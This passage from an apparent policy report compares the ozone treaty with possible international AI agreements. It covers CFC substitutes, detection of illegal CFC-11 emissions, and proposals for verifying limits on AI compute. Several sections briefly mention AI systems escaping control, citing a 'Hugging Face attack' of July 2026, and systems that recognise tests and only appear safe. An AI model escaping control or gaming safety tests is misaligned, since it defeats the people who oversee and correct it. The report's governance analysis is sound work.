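DuPont spent $3–4 million a year developing substitutes in the late 1970s and nothing in the early 1980s, according to Smith (1998). By then, official forecasts of ozone loss had fallen and the Reagan administration seemed unlikely to regulate.

In September 1986, DuPont announced that it would support a worldwide limit on CFC emissions. It said that neither the market nor regulation had given companies enough reason to commercialise most alternatives, and estimated that with the right incentives they could be available in volume in about five years. It still opposed deep cuts. On 4 March 1988 its chairman, Richard Heckert, told US senators that the evidence did not show a need for "dramatic CFC emission reductions", according to a Greenpeace paper, *Du Pont*. On 24 March, nine days after the Ozone Trends Panel reported, DuPont announced that it would stop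 making CFCs.

DuPont said it had simply followed the science. One executive told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects of the decision that week. Maxwell and Briscoe think the more important decision came in 1986 and was in large part commercial. The American aerosol ban had left producers with too many factories, and CFCs had become a low-margin commodity. The replacements would be specialised products that few competitors could make. DuPont also feared that without a treaty, the United States would impose stricter rules on its own companies while European producers carried on.

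Smith adds that DuPont's research spending on substitutes, as a share of sales, stayed below the company's average until 1988, after governments had signed the Montreal Protocol. This suggests that the company wanted to be sure of a market before spending more.

Science, profit and regulation probably all mattered, at different points. The ozone panel's findings best explain why DuPont reversed its position within three weeks in March 1988. Expected profit helps explain why it could do so without much difficulty. But DuPont could expect little profit without regulation, because few customers would pay five times as much for a substitute while the old chemical was still on sale.

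The profits were also less secure than DuPont had hoped. Congress taxed the windfall from rising CFC prices, and DuPont lost the most profitable part of its remaining CFC business when electronics companies switched to water.

### Whether the substitutes were ready in 1987

Sunstein claims that American manufacturers had begun moving to safe alternatives before the ozone treaty. If so, governments mostly confirmed a change that was under way, and the ozone case offers little hope for AI, where no comparable change has begun.

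Dugoua tested this claim by counting patents and scientific articles that mentioned any of 14 candidate substitutes. She compared these counts with those for industrial chemicals that had similar uses but no connection to ozone. After 1987, patents mentioning the substitutes rose by about 400% relative to the comparison group, and articles by about 500%. Another statistical method gave smaller estimates, of about 135% and 180%.

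Dugoua found that patents rose gradually after governments signed the treaty. If companies had finished their inventions earlier and kept them secret until they were sure of a treaty, they should have filed a burst of patents immediately. Chemists had known about many of these molecules for decades, but they still had to test them for toxicity, find cheap ways to make them and redesign equipment around them.

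Her figures cannot fully separate the treaty's effect from that of the science, because the increase in patents became statistically clear only in 1989, after scientists had blamed CFCs for the ozone hole and DuPont had promised to stop making them. Still, the evidence makes it unlikely that good substitutes were already available. In the published version of her paper, Dugoua (2025) concludes that agreements can lead to innovation that makes further cuts affordable. Advocates of an AI agreement can use this finding, because it means a lack of good substitutes today does not rule out a limit.

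### Clean energy and vaccines

Good substitutes for fossil fuels arrived late. In 1992, when governments promised to prevent dangerous warming, solar power was far too expensive to compete with coal. Between 2010 and 2023, the cost of electricity from large new solar farms fell by about 90%, and the price of lithium-ion battery packs fell by a similar proportion. New solar farms are now cheaper than new coal or gas plants in most of the world.

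Governments helped create this market too, but mainly through national subsidies. Germany guaranteed high prices for solar electricity from 2000, and Chinese manufacturers later greatly expanded production. Clean energy still can't replace fossil fuels for every use. Solar panels produce little on winter days, and airlines and cement makers have few cheap alternatives. The profits also go mostly to new companies, so oil and coal producers have more reason to resist than DuPont did.

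Vaccines reduce the harm from an outbreak, but they do not replace any activity that governments have agreed to restrict. Similarly, better defences against computer intrusion could limit the damage from an AI system that escaped control, but they would not make anyone less eager to build such a system.

### Narrow systems and tools

People want frontier AI for many purposes, so we have to judge substitutes for each use separately, as with CFCs. Good substitutes already exist for some scientific work. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which earned two of its developers a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence. Because AlphaFold is a narrow system, built for one task, it cannot plan a break-in or copy itself to another computer.

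*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) lists narrowness among several ways to make AI safer. Developers could also limit what a system can do in the world or how far ahead it can plan. A narrow system can still be misused, though. One that designs useful proteins might also help somebody design a toxin.

Narrow systems are a weaker substitute in that the companies giving up general-purpose AI might not be the ones to profit from them. Most AI models for science come from universities and government institutions, while companies dominate general-purpose AI, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). General-purpose models are also increasingly used in science. Researchers have validated results from Google's AI Co-Scientist, which is built on such a model, in three areas of biomedicine.

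Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at the Future of Life Institute, would allow much more than narrow systems. In his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, he argues that the greatest danger comes from combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence in one system. Developers could still build "tool AI" with one or two of these properties. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow, while a chatbot may be general and intelligent but act only when asked. Aguirre would use limits on compute, licensing and strict legal liability to keep developers from combining all three properties at a high level.

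Tools like these work, since the first version of ChatGPT was roughly one of them, but they are easy to convert into agents. A programmer can do this by connecting a chatbot to other software and running it in a loop, so that each answer becomes the next instruction. The owner of a refrigerator has no similar way to turn HFC-134a into a CFC. A rule on tools would therefore have to cover how people use a model as well as how a company builds it.

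### Scientist AI

Bengio and his colleagues propose "Scientist AI", a system that explains and predicts but has no goals. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes it in more detail and divides its operation into three stages.

First, software labels the training data. If a bank states in a press release that it is sound, the system learns that the bank made this claim on a certain date, not that the claim is true. Only things like direct measurements and proven statements count as facts. The system is meant to explain people's goals and lies, whereas an ordinary language model may learn to imitate them.

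Next, the system learns to estimate the probability that a statement is true, given the evidence. Its training depends only on a fixed dataset and prior assumptions. It never gets a reward for what happens after someone reads an answer, so it has no incentive to manipulate the reader. On hard questions, it can propose intermediate statements, like the steps of a proof, to improve its estimate.

Finally, separate software uses the predictor to estimate how likely an answer or action is to cause harm. It withholds an answer that would raise the odds of harm too far above the odds with no answer.

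The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, this process is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. To cause a serious disaster, a predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. The paper argues that very few possible predictors do this, and that nothing in the training makes them more likely.

So far the case is theoretical. The argument depends on the labelling software, but the paper states only what the software must do and gives no complete method for doing it. The paper also leaves out misuse and honest mistakes. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), from LawZero, the nonprofit where Bengio leads the research, proposes experiments to test the assumptions. Bengio is "very confident" that people can build AI without hidden goals, according to Fortune (2026). Wiblin (2026), introducing an interview with Bengio, notes that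 critics doubt the approach would be as solid in practice and think it may arrive too late to matter.

Even if it works, a Scientist AI might not replace the activity that governments want to restrict. One of its intended uses is as a guardrail that checks an agent's actions and blocks the dangerous ones, which is more like putting a filter on a chimney than switching to a new source of energy. LawZero is also trying to turn the predictor into a capable agent, and Bengio believes he can do this without losing the safety guarantees, but the 2026 proof does not cover such agents. Even LawZero is pursuing them, which suggests that demand for autonomy is strong.

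### What safer designs cost in capability

LawZero claims that its design involves no trade-off between accuracy and safety, because the honesty that makes predictions accurate also makes deception unlikely. But this claim is about predictions, and customers also pay for finished work. A system that withholds risky answers will sometimes withhold useful ones, and checking every action takes extra computing power. Nobody can say how large these drawbacks are until somebody builds a full-scale version and compares it with an ordinary agent.

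The evidence is better for safety measures added to ordinary models. When OpenAI trained its InstructGPT models on human feedback in 2022, their scores fell on some standard language tests, though a change to the training recovered most of the loss. In the same year, Anthropic found that similar training made its small models worse at many tasks but slightly improved its larger ones. In 2025 Anthropic reported that filters blocking requests for help with dangerous weapons increased the computing required by about 24% and made the model refuse an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests.

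These costs are modest, and competitive companies have accepted many of them. But the companies kept the general-purpose model and added protection to it, so we can learn little from their results about how much they would lose by giving up generality or autonomy altogether.

### What buyers want

People who bought refrigerators wanted cold food and did not care which chemical kept it cold. Many buyers of AI want a system that can do almost any task without help, and such a system is also harder to control. The Chinese government's targets for spreading AI through the economy include AI agents. Armed forces may want systems that keep working when an enemy jams their communications. A company that hopes to automate its own AI research needs a system that is both autonomous and broadly capable.

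Doing without autonomy could also be expensive. Suppose an agent can do a day's work with ten minutes of human checking, while a person using a tool needs four hours to get the same result. If that person's time costs $60 an hour, the labour costs $10 with the agent and $240 with the tool. By comparison, the substitute in the refrigerator example added less than 4% to the price.

The contrast with CFCs is only partial because their danger also came from a property that customers valued. CFCs hardly reacted with anything, which made them safe in a kitchen but also let them survive long enough to reach the stratosphere. Chemists got around this by adding hydrogen, which made molecules stable enough for a refrigerator but likely to break down lower in the atmosphere. An equivalent for AI would be an agent that works independently but reliably stops when told to. Researchers have been trying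 to build one for years, and the Hugging Face breach showed that a leading company had not succeeded by July 2026.

### Whether a limit on AI could create a market for substitutes

If governments restricted the most autonomous general systems, companies would have a reason to invest in whatever remained legal. Investors might put more money into narrow tools for medicine or engineering, and a design like Scientist AI would face less competition from ordinary agents. The limit would not have to be strict at first. In the 1987 ozone agreement, governments asked only for cuts that industry thought it could achieve with enough research, and the resulting innovation made deeper cuts cheaper.

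DuPont supported limits partly because it expected to profit from the replacements, and leading AI companies have less reason to expect this. They have invested heavily in general agents, and even those that have called for a slower pace might lose their advantage to makers of specialised tools. They could still profit if a safer design needed as much compute and expertise as general agents do, since few others could build it. But a simple cap on compute would then restrict the safer design too.

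Companies would also research ways around whatever the rule measured. A cap on training compute would reward them for getting the same dangerous abilities from less compute. Chinese developers, who have limited access to advanced chips, already work hard on this kind of efficiency. A ban on "agents" would encourage products that do the same work but fall just outside the legal definition. HFCs caused a similar problem, because they met the rules on ozone but warmed the climate.

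Regulators had ways to compare possible substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals. By the end of 1988, scientists had reported on how 12 of them would behave in the atmosphere, and toxicologists could test them on animals. Nobody has an equally reliable test for whether an AI system will stay under control, particularly when the system may recognise that it is being tested. Without such a test, a limit on AI could create a market for systems that only look safe.

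## Whether outsiders can check compliance

Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether parties keep to an agreement. In the two-rival model, it raises p, a state's confidence that its rival is holding back. How well it works depends on where the evidence is. A factory that makes CFCs leaks some into the shared atmosphere, where scientists can measure them without asking the government responsible. Most of the evidence on what happens in a virus laboratory or an AI company stays inside the building, so outsiders need permission to see it.

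### How air samples exposed banned CFC production

Manufacturers used CFC-11 mainly to make insulating foam. It has no natural sources and lasts for decades in the air, long enough for winds to spread it around the world. The Montreal Protocol required governments to end production by 2010, and they had reported almost none since 2006. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) kept measuring CFC-11 at remote sites.

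The amount of CFC-11 in the air changes each year by what people emit minus what sunlight destroys. The gas has an average lifetime of about 57.5 years, so its concentration would fall by roughly 1.7% a year if all emissions stopped. Between 2002 and 2012 it fell by only about 0.85% a year, because old foam and cooling equipment were still leaking the gas. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues reported in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (2018) that the decline slowed by about half after 2012, although scientists had expected it to speed up as those leaks shrank.

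Rising emissions could explain this, but so could slower destruction of CFC-11 in the stratosphere. Two other measurements pointed to emissions. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres grew by 50%, which fits a new source in the north, where most industry is. At Mauna Loa in Hawaii, autumn air rich in CFC-11 was for the first time also rich in industrial chemicals that eastern Asia emits in large amounts.

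Montzka and colleagues estimated that CFC-11 emissions had risen from about 54,000 tonnes a year in 2002–2012 to 67,000 in 2014–2016, an increase of 13,000 ± 5,000 tonnes. They warned that changes in the stratosphere might account for up to half of the increase. But their simulations with constant emissions did not reproduce the growing difference in concentration between the hemispheres. They also thought demolished buildings and accidental by-production were unlikely to have released enough CFC-11 to explain the rise. The best remaining explanation was that somebody was making it without reporting it.

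In 2019, Matthew Rigby and colleagues traced much of the increase to eastern China. They used measurements from Gosan in South Korea and the Japanese island of Hateruma, where stations record spikes in CFC-11 when polluted air arrives from the mainland. They then simulated how the air travels, using weather models, to work out which emissions would produce those spikes. *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China*, the researchers' account in Dialogue Earth, puts the region's increase at about 7,000 tonnes a year, mostly from Shandong, Hebei and surrounding provinces. That was at least 40–60% of the global increase.

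In 2018, people on the ground found evidence that 18 Chinese companies were using CFC-11 to make foam insulation, according to HVACR News' *Has China halted illegal production of CFC-11?* China's environment ministry disputed the scientists' findings but agreed to set up a monitoring network and increase penalties.

Two papers published in 2021 reported that emissions had fallen again. NOAA's *Factsheet for two papers* (2021) gives these estimates, in thousands of tonnes of CFC-11 a year:

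| Period | World | Eastern China |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 56 ± 10 | 7.2 ± 1.5 |
| 2014–2017 (world: to 2018) | 70 ± 10 | 15 ± 4 |
| 2019 | 52 ± 10 | 5 ± 1 |

The global ranges overlap, but much of the ±10 comes from uncertainty about how long CFC-11 lasts in the air. This shifts every year's estimate in the same direction, so the change from year to year is known more precisely. In *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019* (2021), Montzka, Dutton and colleagues estimated that emissions fell by 18,000 ± 6,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019.

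The fall in eastern China accounted for 60 ± 30% of the global decline, and nobody has identified where the rest came from. Chinese inspectors had found only small amounts of illegal production compared with what the measurements implied, but there was other evidence of it. *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China* (Park, Prinn and Rigby, 2021) reports that emissions of the raw material for CFC-11 also rose and fell there, one to two years ahead of the drop in CFC-11 itself.

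China therefore corrected a violation that it had neither reported nor invited anyone to investigate. This is a very good result for a treaty without inspectors, but emissions began to rise in about 2013 and the first paper did not come out until May 2018. The delay did limited damage because ozone loss builds up slowly. The illegal production will probably add less than 2.5% to the chlorine in the atmosphere. Learning of a rival's secret AI project five years late would do a government much more harm.

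### Where the monitoring network falls short

Scientists can detect extra emissions from almost anywhere, but they need a nearby station to locate the source, ideally less than about 1,000–2,000 km away, according to the treaty's Ozone Secretariat. The stations at Gosan and Hateruma happened to be well placed for eastern China. NRDC's *World Ozone and Climate Treaty Needs More Eyes on the Sky* quotes a 2020 report that found coverage largely absent for all of South America, most of Africa and much of Asia, among other regions.

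These gaps matter for HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that forms as a by-product when factories make the refrigerant HCFC-22. Air measurements put global emissions in 2023 at 14,200 ± 700 tonnes, but a technical panel's total for known industrial sources was only 1,600 to 3,700 tonnes. The two expert panels cannot explain the difference, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Issues for discussion* (2025), and regional measurements account for only 43 ± 10% of the total. Inside Climate News' *A Restricted Climate Super Pollutant Is Pumped Out at Far Higher Levels* notes that the network cannot measure emissions from India and Russia, which also make HCFC-22. Governments therefore know that some figures are badly wrong but cannot tell who supplied them.

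Experts have proposed ten new monitoring locations and prioritized five. By mid-2026, Brazil, South Africa and Vietnam had expressed interest in hosting stations, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Enhancing the regional atmospheric monitoring of substances controlled by the Montreal Protocol* (2026). Scientists can check a country without its consent, but only if there is a willing host within range.

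Monitoring can also reveal flaws in the rules. Governments let companies use ozone-depleting chemicals as raw materials for other products, assuming that only about 0.5% would leak. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that a study published in April 2026 put the leakage at about 3.6%, enough to delay the ozone layer's recovery over the middle latitudes by about seven years.

### Greenhouse gases

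Carbon dioxide is harder to trace to a country than CFC-11. Scientists know precisely how fast its global concentration is rising, but oceans and plants exchange roughly twenty times as much carbon with the air each year as people release by burning fossil fuels. A modest change in one country's emissions is therefore hard to detect.

Governments therefore calculate most of their carbon dioxide emissions from fuel statistics, multiplying the coal, oil and gas burned by the carbon in each. Any error in the statistics carries over into the emissions figures. In 2015, revised Chinese figures showed that the country had burned up to 17% more coal in some years than it had reported. Outsiders had suspected errors but could not have supplied the correct number.

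Satellites can now detect large methane leaks from individual gas wells and landfills, and estimate carbon dioxide emissions from some big power stations. They also make it almost impossible to hide a power station, so disputes about compliance tend to be about how much is emitted.

At the Copenhagen climate summit in 2009, American negotiators wanted outsiders to review China's emissions cuts, and Chinese negotiators objected that this would infringe their sovereignty. They settled on "international consultations and analysis". Under the Paris Agreement, experts review what governments report but have no right to inspect anything. This review is probably enough for targets that each state sets for itself.

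### The origin of COVID-19

Scientists anywhere can study the virus that causes COVID-19, but its genome alone has not shown how the first person caught it. To find out, they need early patients' records, samples from animals sold in markets, laboratory notebooks and other evidence from Wuhan, the Chinese city with the first known cases. Some of this evidence was perishable, and Chinese authorities controlled access to nearly all of it.

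An international team visited Wuhan in early 2021 for a joint study with Chinese scientists. Members said they had asked for the raw data on 174 early cases and received only summaries. The team called a laboratory accident "extremely unlikely", but the head of the WHO, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said the team had not investigated that possibility enough. China rejected the WHO's proposal for a second phase that would include laboratory audits.

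The WHO then set up a standing group of outside scientists, the Scientific Advisory Group for the Origins of Novel Pathogens. In its June 2025 report, the group concluded that most of the available evidence favoured a natural spread from animals, either directly from bats or through another species, but it could not rule out a laboratory accident. China had not provided hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, detailed information on the animals sold in Wuhan's markets, or records of the work and safety conditions at the city's laboratories. China says it has shared what it has. The group had also not received other governments' intelligence reports.

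Outsiders have sometimes made progress with limited access. In early 2023, scientists outside China noticed that Chinese researchers had uploaded genetic data from swabs taken at a Wuhan market three years earlier. They downloaded the data before it disappeared from the database. Some of the swabs that had tested positive for the COVID-19 virus also contained traces of raccoon dogs, which can catch it. This strengthened the case that the pandemic began at the market but didn't prove it.

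China's refusals do not show which explanation is right, because a government might keep outsiders away to hide an accident, to avoid embarrassment or out of habit. Inspectors under a nuclear treaty can treat a refusal as a sign of a violation, and the treaty can make the refusal itself a violation. The health regulations give nobody a right to inspect a laboratory, so China broke no inspection rule by refusing.

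### What outsiders can see of AI

In *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, expects verification to build confidence in AI rules much as it has in arms control and climate agreements. But climate scientists can learn a great deal from the outside, while arms inspectors often have to enter the sites they check. Checking compliance with AI rules requires some outside monitoring and some on-site inspection.

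The physical infrastructure for frontier AI is hard to hide. An H100 chip draws up to 700 watts, or about twice that including the rest of its server and cooling. A site with 100,000 of them needs about 140 megawatts, roughly as much as 100,000 American homes. Satellites can photograph the buildings, cooling equipment and substations, and grid operators know where the power goes. A few companies also dominate the supply of chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the advanced ones, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. Outsiders know less about the chips that China now produces for itself.

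None of this shows what the chips are doing. From above, a data centre training a dangerous model looks the same as one answering customers' questions. Outsiders also cannot easily see improvements in algorithms. If a rule capped training compute and algorithmic efficiency doubled every year, then after three years a developer could train a model under the cap that would previously have needed eight times as much compute.

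Internal use is just as hard to observe. During the Hugging Face attack in July 2026, someone counting OpenAI's chips or watching its electricity use would probably have seen nothing unusual.

### Proposals for verifying an AI agreement

Much of the research comes from a small group of specialists in the United States and Britain. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND that had not been peer reviewed when it appeared, divides verification into two parts. Inspectors would have to confirm that a state's declared uses of large-scale compute (thousands of AI chips running for several months) follow the rules. They would also have to confirm that the state has no undeclared large-scale uses, in known or hidden data centres.

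Chip accounting is meant to deal with hidden data centres. Manufacturers would give each advanced chip an identity and record who bought it, and owners would report where it was. Inspectors would then visit data centres and check a random sample. They would not need to examine every chip. Suppose a site has misreported 1% of its chips. The chance that a random sample of 300 includes at least one of them is

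1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

and that is about the same whether the site has 20,000 chips or a million. The American chip rule of November 2026 already requires suppliers to track how much computing power they provide to Chinese-owned companies. But it serves one government's export policy, and China would hardly accept it as neutral accounting.

Once inspectors have confirmed how many chips an owner has, they still have to work out what the owner uses them for. One proposal is to have a developer keep a record of a training run, including its data, code and saved copies of the model at various stages. Inspectors would repeat a few randomly chosen stretches on computers that both sides trust and check that the results match. They would also compare the total computing the developer declared with power readings. If a developer declares 60 days of training but the meters show 90 days at full load, 30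 days of computing are unaccounted for.

Baker and colleagues group the possible methods into six largely independent "layers". The table gives each layer's purpose and the paper's assessment of it.

| Layer | How it would work | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Features built into chips | Chips keep protected records of their work for confidential analysis | Could reveal the most, but has unsolved technical problems and serious security challenges |
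| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted compare the data passing between chips with the declared work | Some versions fit existing chips; the strongest need redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | Readings show whether declared work accounts for all the computing done | Fits existing chips, but has unsolved technical problems and needs trusted computers for analysis |
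| Whistleblower programmes | Staff can report violations confidentially | Ready to implement; effectiveness unclear |
| Interviews with staff | Inspectors look for inconsistencies between accounts | Simple and used before; effectiveness unclear |
| National intelligence | Each state uses its own spies and intercepted communications | Possible without the other side's consent; hard for third parties to confirm |

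The paper offers a plausible solution to every practical problem it identifies, and suggests that each layer could eventually provide meaningful evidence of its own. According to the paper, a determined state could probably get around the three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress, but governments could set up the three layers that depend on people fairly soon. This assessment draws on published research, original analysis and interviews with 18 experts, not on trials in working data centres.

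Several imperfect layers can add up to a useful check. If each of the three layers that depend on people had a 30% chance of catching a violation, and they worked independently, together they would catch it about 66% of the time. But in a country where employees are afraid to talk, whistleblower programmes and interviews could both fail for the same reason, and the combined figure would be closer to 50%. Those odds might deter a company, but they might not satisfy a government that expects to lose a great deal if its rival cheats.

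The other major study, *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), is more encouraging in tone. This University of Oxford report examines five families of possible agreements and finds workable ways to check some of them, even under deliberately pessimistic assumptions about the technology and the politics. However, detailed rules on mobile devices in sensitive areas such as weapons would face severe political challenges. The understanding on military operations that Bessent described in November would therefore be hard to verify, because a navy would have to let a rival examine its command systems to prove that it was complying.

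Even perfect checks show only that a state has followed a rule. Baker and colleagues point out that whether the rule makes AI safer is a separate question. Poor measurement of the threat therefore also limits what verification can achieve.

### Showing enough without showing too much

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman think that checks often fail for a reason better technology may not remove. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), they argue that a state has to open itself up enough to prove it is complying, but what it reveals may help its rival defeat it. Suppose a rival needs to see at least an amount m of the state's activities to be satisfied, and the state can safely show at most an amount s. They can agree only if

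m ≤ s

Coe and Vaynman test this on three cases: Iraq after the Gulf War of 1991, the great powers between the two world wars, and the Cold War. Together, these cases account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries. In Iraq, Saddam Hussein had reasons to obstruct UN weapons inspectors even where he had little left to hide, because they might learn how he protected himself and where his forces were weak. In January 1999, American officials acknowledged that US intelligence had used the inspections as cover for spying on Iraq.

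Countries had to reveal almost nothing for others to check compliance with limits on CFCs. Stations in Korea and Japan detected Chinese emissions, which revealed nothing about the factories except roughly where they were. In the 1970s, satellites similarly let each superpower monitor the other's missile launchers without sending inspectors in. Checking compliance with an AI agreement would probably require countries to reveal much more, since inspectors need to know what the chips were doing. The amount countries can safely reveal may be small.

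One reason outside inspection of AI is difficult is that models are easy to steal. An inspector can measure a missile without being able to take it, but anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, has the model. A competitor could also learn how to catch up from the model's training code and data.

A second reason is that data centres make good targets. When the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their missile bases were, an example supporters of AI verification often mention, each also had submarines at sea that would survive an attack on those bases. A country has no equivalent reserve for a handful of giant data centres, and a rival that feared losing the AI race might use their exact layout to plan an attack.

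Researchers hope to reduce m by designing checks that reveal only whether a rule was kept. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, which published the Oxford study, describes the ideal as a scheme that proves one state's compliance to another while protecting both sides' most important secrets. For example, a sealed computer could compare a training record with the rules and report only "yes" or "no". Both governments would have to be sure that the computer reported accurately and leaked nothing, so each would want to inspect its design and have a say in who built it.

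China has shown how difficult it could be to check compliance using the chips themselves. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 chips it was selling in China had "backdoors" that would let outsiders track them or switch them off. American lawmakers had proposed that exported chips report their location. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. A chip that reports its workload to inspectors would openly do some of what the regulator feared, and an American company would probably have designed it.

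### Telling civilian from military uses

In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and another political scientist, Tristan Volpe, use two properties to assess for which technologies this problem is worst. The first is how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones. If that is hard, inspectors have to look more closely, so m is higher. The second is how deeply the technology is built into the economy and the armed forces. If it is widely used, close inspection exposes many things unrelated to the agreement, so s is lower.

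Limits on long-range missiles are easier for outsiders to check than limits on AI, because missiles don't resemble anything in civilian use and are kept in a few dedicated places. The same AI model, however, can summarise invoices or help plan an air strike, and the same data centre may serve hospitals, banks and an intelligence agency.

This argument has less force against an agreement on loss of control. Inspectors would have to tell military from civilian uses under a treaty that banned only military AI, but not under one that required safety tests for every model above a certain size, because a civilian model could escape control as easily as a military one. They would instead have to establish how much computing went into the model and whether it passed the tests. That removes much of the difficulty of telling uses apart, but inspectors would still have to enter buildings that contain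 other people's secrets.

### Whether nuclear inspectors started with better tools

Supporters of an AI agreement can reply that nuclear verification also began without adequate tools. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023), an earlier study by the lead author of the six-layer paper, largely supports them. Each of the strongest nuclear verification systems followed a weaker one. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) first checked only research reactors and later checked all of a country's declared nuclear facilities. The superpowers accepted inspections for medium-range missiles before they accepted them for long-range ones.

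In its early inspections, the IAEA concentrated on facilities that governments had declared, and it repeatedly missed secret ones. Iraq came close to building a bomb while inspectors were visiting regularly. After the 1991 war exposed the programme, governments gave inspectors much greater powers to look for undeclared sites. Baker finds that the strongest verification systems now in wide use have had no known major failure, though they have faced only a few known attempts at serious violations.

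From this record, Baker concludes that the main foreseeable problems of checking AI chips could become no worse than those that states managed with nuclear weapons. He estimates, very roughly, that inspecting data centres would cost about the same as nuclear inspections or less. His conclusion depends on researchers developing secure, affordable ways to inspect chips without exposing secrets, and on governments setting up a limited system early so that they can expand it later. He considers only training on very large numbers of specialised chips. He also noted in 2023 that states were less willing to pay for checks on AI than on nuclear weapons.

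The history suggests that governments don't need perfect checks before they sign an agreement, but it offers less guidance on what they can check first. Nuclear inspectors had a physical advantage from the start, because uranium and plutonium are radioactive, scarce and difficult to produce. They could weigh the material and compare it with the records. Inspectors can count chips in a similar way, but not trained models, because a copy of a model weighs nothing.

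Governments may also have less time to correct failures of verification with AI than they had with nuclear weapons. More than twenty years passed between the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 and the discovery of Iraq's nuclear weapons programme. The failure to detect it sooner did not lead to a nuclear attack, so governments could learn from it and try again. If one uncontrolled AI system could cause a global catastrophe, they might not get a second attempt. A partial verification system would still catch some violations in the meantime, but it would also give some false reassurance.

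The 1963 test ban covered only the nuclear tests that the United States and the Soviet Union could each monitor from outside. Scientists could detect explosions in the air, but small underground tests were hard to tell from earthquakes. The United States wanted at least seven on-site inspections a year, and the Soviet Union offered no more than three. They could not agree, so they banned tests in the air, in space and under water, and went on testing underground. An AI agreement based on the same compromise would cover the construction of large data centres but not what companies do with their models internally, which is where the Hugging Face attack began.

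## Which conditions could be recreated for AI

Some of the conditions that helped the Montreal Protocol were lucky facts about chemistry, but governments created others. They set up expert panels, restricted trade with countries outside the treaty and paid to convert factories in poorer countries. Each has a possible counterpart for AI that would change at least one quantity in the model of two rivals.

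### The small number of producers

One condition that favoured cooperation on ozone already exists in AI, where a few producers dominate. In the mid-1980s, DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, and a handful of other chemical companies made most of the rest. The United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China has 15%, according to a UN panel's figures in The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). Companies in the two countries develop almost all the leading general-purpose models. An agreement between the two governments could therefore cover nearly every frontier developer, whereas a climate agreement has to cover dozens of large emitters.

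This advantage could shrink. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) points out that almost all Chinese models are open source. Anyone with suitable hardware can therefore download and modify them. Limits on training would still apply to the company that builds such a model, but limits on use would have to apply to everyone with a copy.

### Scientific panels

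The Montreal Protocol requires governments to review its limits at least every four years, using current evidence. Three expert panels prepare for these reviews, covering the atmosphere, effects such as skin cancer, and substitutes and their costs. The panel on substitutes included engineers from companies that used CFCs, who could tell governments which uses would be easy to give up. For climate, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has assessed the evidence since 1988, and governments approve its summaries line by line.

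One of AI's two rough equivalents is the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at a 2023 summit in Bletchley, England. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), 29 countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, each nominated someone to the report's advisory panel, but the experts writing it had full discretion over the content. China backed the 2026 edition, but the United States, which had supported the first, declined to.

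The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members serve for three years and report annually, according to Minkara, of the UN's information centre in Washington. In February 2026 the Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. China voted in favour, according to Star Tribune's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence*. The news aggregator Particle.news reports that the United States had asked for the vote and called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate.

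China therefore supports both bodies and the United States supports neither. In the model, a panel works by raising q, a government's estimate of the probability that the threat is real, and by bringing the two governments' estimates closer together. With the values used earlier (B = 100, c = 20, r = 40), a government that puts q at 0.5 will not restrain itself however much it trusts its rival. If a panel persuaded it that q was 0.7, it would restrain itself once it was 86% sure that its rival would too. But a panel can only persuade a government that listens to it. American hostility to such bodies also extends beyond AI, since Trump's January 2026 order to leave the UN climate convention covered the IPCC as well.

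Critics doubt that the UN panel has earned this kind of trust even from governments that support it. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) note in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the panel names its funders (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but does not publish the amounts or its members' interests. The panel warns that AI developers do many safety assessments themselves, but relies on developers' evidence for many of its own claims. Ahmed (2026) alleges in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* that the panel has close ties to donors who financed the companies it assesses. The two AI reports are also not independent of each other, because Yoshua Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other.

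Tucker and colleagues consider line-by-line approval by governments the IPCC's most serious independence problem. That is a fair concern about the science, but approval also helps diplomacy, because governments find it harder to dispute a sentence they have already accepted. Neither AI report has this advantage. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI for a bloc of developing countries, calls the balance between scientific credibility and political legitimacy fragile.

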